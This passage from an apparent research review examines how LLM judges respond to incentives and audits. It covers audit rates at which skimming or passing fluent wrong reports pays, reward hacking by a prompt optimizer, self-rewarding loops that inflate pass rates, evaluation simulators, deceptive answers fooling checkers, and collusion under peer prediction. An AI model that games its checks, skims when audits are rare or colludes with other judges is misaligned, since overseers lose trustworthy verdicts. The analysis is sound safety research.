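Even if the judges did respond to consequences, the consequences were for another model. An examiner may pass a borderline student because a fail would end his degree, and still take no extra care when she hears that somebody will check her marks. Accountability and reputation depend on the second kind of response, and the experiment tested only the first. (The notices are slightly ambiguous here. They follow the words "You are a helpful AI assistant" and refer only to "models" with low scores, so a judge could conceivably take itself to be the one under evaluation.)

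Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, come closer, although their model solved problems instead of judging other work. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, arithmetic and calendar questions with definite answers. They praised caution in one set of prompts and confident, concise answers in another. On the longer reasoning setting, the model got 19 of 24 right with the caution prompts and 16 with the confidence prompts. On the medium setting, it got 15 right with either. Across both settings, it gave 4 confident wrong answers with the caution prompts and 8 with the confidence prompts.

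This is some evidence that incentive wording changes the kind of mistakes a model makes. But with 24 questions in each condition, accuracy would have to differ by roughly 25 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Praise for caution is also a hint about how to answer, so a model that hedges more after reading it may be following the hint rather than responding to the praise as an incentive.

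Ahmed and colleagues also tested the threat of review. One prompt said that someone would review the model's reasoning and asked it to show its steps, while the other asked only for the final answer, as briefly as possible. The model's hidden reasoning was more than 1,000 characters longer with the review prompt. Its accuracy hardly changed, with one fewer right answer out of 24 at the medium setting and two more at the longer one. Accountability also slowed professional regulators, but it improved their judgment, and there is no similar sign that the longer reasoning helped the model. Only the review prompt asked for steps, so that request alone may explain the extra length.

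Dutta and Moharir challenged the verdicts of actual judges, and one kind of challenge, a message claiming that outside experts disagreed, resembles being called to account. It was the most effective kind, reversing 74% of choices when it argued for the answer the judge had rejected and 31.7% when it named an answer regardless of the judge's choice. Across all the challenges that argued for the rejected answer, 64% of the reversals that could be compared with human preferences moved away from them. The examiner would have defended her marks, but these judges gave up good verdicts because somebody claimed authority. Their new reasons had little in common with the old ones, which suggests that they were justifying the change afterwards instead of correcting an error.

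According to *Jagged Judges* (2026), most judges today give a single verdict and probably never receive a reply, but automated moderation could let an affected person, or an AI system acting for them, argue for reconsideration. A judge that gives way to any claim of expertise would make such appeals easy to abuse. Giving way after a challenge is also weak evidence of how the judge would behave if it knew beforehand that a review was coming, which is when accountability is supposed to help.

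No published study seems to have directly tested whether a judge changes its verdicts when told beforehand that somebody will audit them and that mistakes will count against it. An experimenter could do this without much difficulty by having a judge mark 400 research reports, half of which cite an invented study, with and without a notice about the audit. If 10% of verdicts flip on an identical rerun, the noise formula gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points for the overall pass rate and 2.2 points for each half of the reports. An improvement of 8 or 10 points in the share of bad reports caught would therefore be clearly visible.

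The experimenter would have to look at the good reports too. Suppose the judge normally catches 60% of the bad reports and wrongly fails 10% of the good ones. If the notice raises these figures to 70% and 20%, the judge has become stricter, and half the reports it newly fails are sound. If it catches 70% and still wrongly fails only 10%, it is doing better work. The notice should also avoid mentioning sources. Otherwise the judge may catch more invented studies because the notice directed its attention to sources, as any good instruction would, rather than because of the penalty.

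## Whether rewarding an evaluator for passing checks makes it more accurate

If a safeguard works on a judge, the judge's verdicts move towards whatever earns a reward. That reward depends on a check, which can also be wrong. The judge becomes more accurate when the check is good. With a poor check, it gets better at passing without necessarily becoming more accurate, and its record improves just as much.

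*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an extreme case. A language model judge rated code quality from 1 to 5, and a second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without scores, and the surrounding program filled in a 3 wherever a score was missing. The system adopted the rewrite because the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92.

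The check measured only the average distance from the reference ratings. Suppose four programs have reference ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5 ranks them correctly but is off by 1 every time. A judge that gives every program a 3 is off by 0.5 on average, although it can't tell good code from bad.

### How often somebody has to look properly

Many judges will face a mixture of cheap checks and occasional thorough ones. Take a report that is fluent but wrong, because it relies on an invented study. A weak checker skims it, likes it, and gives the judge a reward of 0.9 for passing it and 0.1 for flagging it. A full auditor opens the sources and gives 0 for a pass and 1 for a flag. If audits cover a random share *q* of cases, the average rewards are

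pass: 0.9 × (1 − *q*)

flag: 0.1 × (1 − *q*) + *q*

The evaluator gets more reward for flagging the bad report than for passing it when *q*, the share of cases audited, is greater than 0.8 × (1 − *q*). This means *q* must exceed 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44%. If only 5% of cases are audited, the average reward is 0.855 for passing the bad report and 0.145 for flagging it.

Few developers would have the resources to audit 44% of verdicts, but a developer can audit fewer by giving each audited case more weight. If an audited case counts ten times as much as any other, the condition becomes 10*q* > 0.8 × (1 − *q*), and auditing about 7% of verdicts is enough. The calculation is the same for a judge that anticipates audits, as in Clymer and colleagues' deterrence inequality, and for one that only learns from past rewards.

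In training, however, multiplying the rewards by ten changes nothing if the auditor checks every attempt at a case, because J1's training method cancels out the size of the rewards. The method also makes the weak checker's rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 equivalent to the auditor's 1 and 0, which raises the break-even rate from 44% to 50%. A developer could instead train on each audited case ten times, which would lower the rate to about 9%.

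These figures assume that the judge knows the report is wrong. If the judge is only 80% sure, and an audit also rewards passing a sound report, the expected audit reward for flagging exceeds that for passing by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 instead of 1, and the break-even audit rate rises from 44% to 57%. If the judge is 60% sure, the break-even rate is 80%. The weak checker therefore influences a judge's verdicts most when the judge is in doubt.

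Audits must also be hard to predict. If the university audits only medical reports, the judge can get the most reward by flagging bad medical reports and passing any non-medical report that reads well.

### When careful reading pays

The judge may need to reason for longer to find out whether a report is wrong. Suppose longer reasoning raises its chance of a correct verdict from 0.6 to 0.8 but costs 0.05, because the developer penalises the use of computing time. Suppose also that only audits pay, with 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Longer reasoning is worthwhile when

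0.8*q* − 0.05 > 0.6*q*

which requires *q* to exceed 0.05 / 0.2, or 25%. If audited cases count tenfold, 2.5% is enough.

Adding the weak checker's rewards makes this worse. If the audit rate *q* is 30%, passing a fluent report earns more reward than flagging it, even when the judge is certain that the report is wrong. Reading the report carefully can't change the judge's best verdict, so it only reduces the judge's reward by 0.05. A judge trained this way would learn to skim fluent reports, although the same audit rate would have made it read them carefully without the weak checker's rewards.

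A weak check can therefore be worse than no check. Without the check, the judge would earn *q* for flagging the bad report and nothing for passing it, so even rare audits would train the judge to flag such reports, though slowly. The weak check still provides useful feedback on the reports it gets right, so whether to keep it depends on how often fluent reports are wrong.

### A referee with an infallible review

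All of this assumes that a full audit finds the truth. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines what a reward can achieve with and without such an audit. Eliciting latent knowledge means training an AI system to report what it believes, including about things that people cannot check.

In one of their examples, a football referee has to decide whether a player is offside. She relies on her linesmen, who are right 99% of the time. After the match, an infallible video review checks every call, and she gets a reward for each correct one. She can't see the video when she makes the call, so her best policy is always to make the call she thinks is most likely right.

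Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the one the speaker considers most probable given what she has observed. The referee is honest but not truthful when she follows linesmen who are mistaken. So is another referee who overrules his linesmen's correct signals because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes. The video review gives both referees a reason to be honest, but it does not give the first one better information or correct the second one's false belief. Under some technical conditions, a sufficiently capable system with enough information gives honest answers that are also always truthful.

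Without the video, a fallible person has to decide which calls were right, and the referee is rewarded for matching that person's best guess. She could still say what she believes, or she could predict what that person will believe and say that instead. Friedl and colleagues call the second approach being an evaluation simulator.

If the evaluator's mistakes are random, the system may still earn the most reward by being honest. For example, if a clerk enters one result in ten wrongly and nobody can tell which, a correct verdict earns the reward 90% of the time and a wrong one 10%. If the mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn, such as believing any report with a confident tone, the system earns the most reward by repeating them. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in the settings they consider, every system that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions then becomes an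 evaluation simulator.

Their impossibility result covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. In their example, an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty. Her labels are right for every program used in training, but she would miss a subtle, deliberately hidden fault. A model that predicts whether programs work and a model that predicts what the engineer will say would therefore receive identical rewards in training. The two models differ only on programs with such hidden faults, where an honest answer would be most useful. If nothing else in training favors one model over the other, training may produce either.

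Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result is that such training cannot guarantee an honest judge, because it could produce an evaluation simulator instead. They do not estimate how likely that is. Real training might favour either the honest model or the simulator, for instance because one is simpler to learn, and a developer who could inspect a model's internal workings might be able to reward the honest one. The proof also concerns ideal systems that always choose the best policy, which no existing judge does. But it means that a perfect score on audited cases cannot show what a judge will do with reports that would have fooled the auditors.

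Friedl and colleagues also explain why economists' methods for getting people to reveal what they know do not solve this problem. An auctioneer takes the bidders' preferences as given and hands over the goods, so bidders can benefit from bidding honestly in that same auction. Training, however, has to produce a system that will answer honestly later, when no reward follows. A university that keeps auditing its judge and retraining it on the results is more like the auctioneer. If it freezes the judge after training, it has to hope that the judge learned honesty rather than the auditors' habits.

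### Training against a judge without an answer key

Real checkers make mistakes that a model can learn. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) put a small open model, Qwen3-4B, through a self-rewarding loop on school mathematics problems, in which the model judged its own answers without an answer key. Zhou also compared the final answers with a key that neither the model nor the judge saw.

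On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by using an answer format that discouraged working through the problems. On a smaller set of problems, the original judge, with its weights frozen, accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter on average, so padding doesn't explain the change.

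When Zhou repeated the training with rewards based on the answer key, the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's rewards, not the training method.

A judge can wrongly pass only answers that are wrong, so its pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most

1 − accuracy

With 20% accuracy, the gap could be at most 80 points, and it reached 74. When the model could write out its working, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

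Adding more judges did not solve the problem, so a second opinion from a similar judge is a poor substitute for an audit. Zhou used a panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The panel still passed 55% of the trained model's wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% across three runs. When Zhou used the panel's decision as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge that played no part in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

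When Zhou repeated the experiment with another model, Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose clearly in only three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

These experiments rewarded a model for its answers to problems, so applying the result to evaluators is an extrapolation. But a judge is in much the same position as Zhou's model when another judge grades its verdicts. If the grader has no answer key, the judge can earn more reward by learning which verdicts sound right.

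Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to match the scores of a strong model, which they used as their standard. The small judges matched it very closely on ordinary answers. They were then used to train models that answer users' requests. Models trained against judges that had learned only to give scores came to score highly with those judges but poorly with the strong model. Other judges had also learned to reason like the strong model, and models trained against them scored highly with both, but did so by giving deceptive answers. The same kind of answer also won undeserved high scores from a different judge on a public benchmark.

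Training made the judges agree with their checker so closely that an answer that fooled a judge could also fool the checker. High agreement on ordinary answers didn't reveal this problem. The strong model's scores couldn't reveal it either, because they were also high for the deceptive answers. The researchers found the problem by reading the deceptive answers.

### Making the judge answer first

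Zhou found a way to make a judge accept fewer wrong answers without rewarding or penalizing it. The judge usually reads a problem and a proposed answer, then decides whether the answer is right. Telling it to rework the problem before deciding helped little, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. But when it had to write down its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout.

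The judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, so it was already able to detect the errors. Changing its procedure would help more than strengthening its incentive. In a stricter version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, and a program compared the two answers. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, it passed none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented score inflation, but the trained model's accuracy stayed about the same.

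This procedure is only as good as the judge's own answers. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested it on four small programming tasks. A model wrote programs in batches of eight, and the two that scored best served as examples for the next batch. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, set up as a popular evaluation package recommends. Hidden tests, which did not affect selection, showed whether the programs worked.

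The table gives the number of programs, out of 96, that scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, for two runs of each kind:

| Task | Usual procedure | Judge answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the other two tasks, the model wrote correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to exploit.

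In the interval task, the usual judge found the faulty line in a leading program, described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks. Having the judge solve the task before grading removed the problem because its own solution was correct. In the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, and programs with the same mistake matched it. In one run, the final programs did exactly as well on the hidden tests as the judge's faulty solution.

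Gozel also asked the judge to solve each task three times. It solved the interval task only once, so its perfect results there may be partly luck. A smaller and cheaper judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the same task every time and, under the usual procedure, was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs. The study is small, but it suggests that developers could benefit from having a judge attempt some of the tasks, and marking its attempts against tests it hasn't seen, before they decide how often to audit it.

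Answering first also requires an answer that a program can match, and research reports don't have one. Zhou leaves such open-ended work to future research.

### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction is a method from economics for rewarding answers that nobody can verify. It pays each participant according to how much their answer helps to predict somebody else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after it reads another's. The participant whose answer the expert reads earns

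score = ln P(other answer, given this one) − ln P(other answer)

Suppose two judges, A and B, check the same reports independently, and each flags 20% of them. When A flags a report, B flags it 60% of the time, and when A passes one, B flags it 10% of the time. If both flag a report, A earns ln(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.10. If A passes a report that B flags, A earns ln(0.1 / 0.2), or about −0.69. A earns an average of 0.11 per report with honest verdicts. If A reversed every verdict while the expert still treated them as honest, it would average −0.48, and if it passed everything, it would average −0.04.

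Rewarding A simply for agreeing with B would work much less well. A's honest verdicts match B's 84% of the time, but A could reach 80% by passing every report without reading it.

Qiu and colleagues adapt the standard theorem to language models. If the participants and the expert have the same beliefs about how answers are related, then honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, so nobody can gain by being the only one to depart from it, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for groups whose beliefs differ, if the groups are large and varied enough.

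But there are other equilibria, such as both judges passing every report. If B passes everything, nothing A says can help predict B's verdicts, so A gets zero reward whatever it does and has no reason to read the reports. Each judge is worse off than under honesty, unless the effort of careful reading outweighs the 0.11 reward it brings. Judges that started training by passing everything might never stop, because every verdict they tried would get the same reward.

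Judges can also coordinate on something unrelated to quality. Suppose half of all report titles begin with a letter from A to M, and both judges flag exactly those reports. Once the expert has learned the pattern, each verdict predicts the other perfectly and earns ln(1 / 0.5), or about 0.69, more than six times the score for honest verdicts. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only participants that change their own private answers, and both judges can see the title. Judges built on the same model might converge on such a pattern without communicating, for instance because they share a dislike of some writing style.

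The published results are nevertheless encouraging. Qiu and colleagues used peer-prediction scores to train a model with 8 billion weights that earlier training had made deceptive. It recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert model used for scoring had only 0.135 billion weights. Ordinary language-model judges did worse than guessing when judging deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. However, the scored models were answering questions rather than judging other work.

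### An overseer with a stake in the result

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, extend the payments to the model that compares the answers, which they call the overseer. It doesn't decide which of two answers is better. It reads two responses, such as two summaries, and decides whether they come from the same source document. Some pairs really do, and a program creates the others by shuffling responses. The question therefore has an answer key, even though the quality of the summaries has none. The score is

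score = share of real pairs recognised + share of shuffled pairs rejected − 1

An overseer that recognises 90% of real pairs and rejects 80% of shuffled ones scores 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. One that calls every pair real scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Each writer's reward comes from the scores of the pairs it belongs to, and the overseer's reward is the sum of the writers' rewards. Apart from chance variation, no way of sorting the pairs can score more than the information the responses share, so the overseer gets the highest reward by telling real pairs from shuffled ones as well as it can. A writer cannot increase the shared information just by distorting what it took from its document, so an honest summary is rewarded at least as much as a distorted one.

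Their main theorem limits how much shared information anyone can certify from a finite number of pairs. It covers methods that assume nothing about how the responses are distributed. Let *N* be the number of pairs and *M* = 2*kN*², where a larger *k* makes the limit more certain to hold. The most that such a method can reliably certify is

usual (Shannon) measure of information: ln *M*

measure behind the score above: 1 − 1/*M*

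With 100 pairs and *k* = 20, *M* is 400,000. The limit on the usual measure is about 12.9, and raising that limit by 1 takes 65% more pairs. The score above can never exceed 1, and its limit is 0.9999975, so the theorem barely restricts it. This is a reason to prefer that score, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real overseer will come close to the limit.

Robertson and Koyejo tested the idea on ten collections of translations, summaries and peer reviews, with GPT-4o-mini as the overseer. Some writers had instructions to be faithful, and others to distort the content or make little effort. The overseer's scores separated the two groups by more than half a standard deviation in all ten collections. When the same model instead judged which response was better, its judgments separated the groups by that much in nine collections with reference material but only four without it. Without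 reference material, it also favored the worse group on average in three collections.

A harder test compared individual pairs of responses. In nine of the collections, a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair with one faithful and one problematic response 70% to 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also made superficial changes to one set of summaries, such as flipping capitalization or adding strings of Xs. The overseer was still right 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for the judge with reference material.

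The experiment tested the score without training the overseer on its rewards, so the results do not show that rewarding an overseer makes it more accurate. On peer reviews, the material closest to a judge's own work, it was right only 54% of the time in the harder test.

Robertson and Koyejo also mention an attack they did not try, in which a writer packs in as much detail from the source as possible. This would raise the score and could make the response worse. A judge rewarded on this score could do the same by filling its verdicts with facts from the report. Its verdicts would closely match another judge's, and the score would show that both had read the report, but not that either had opened the sources.
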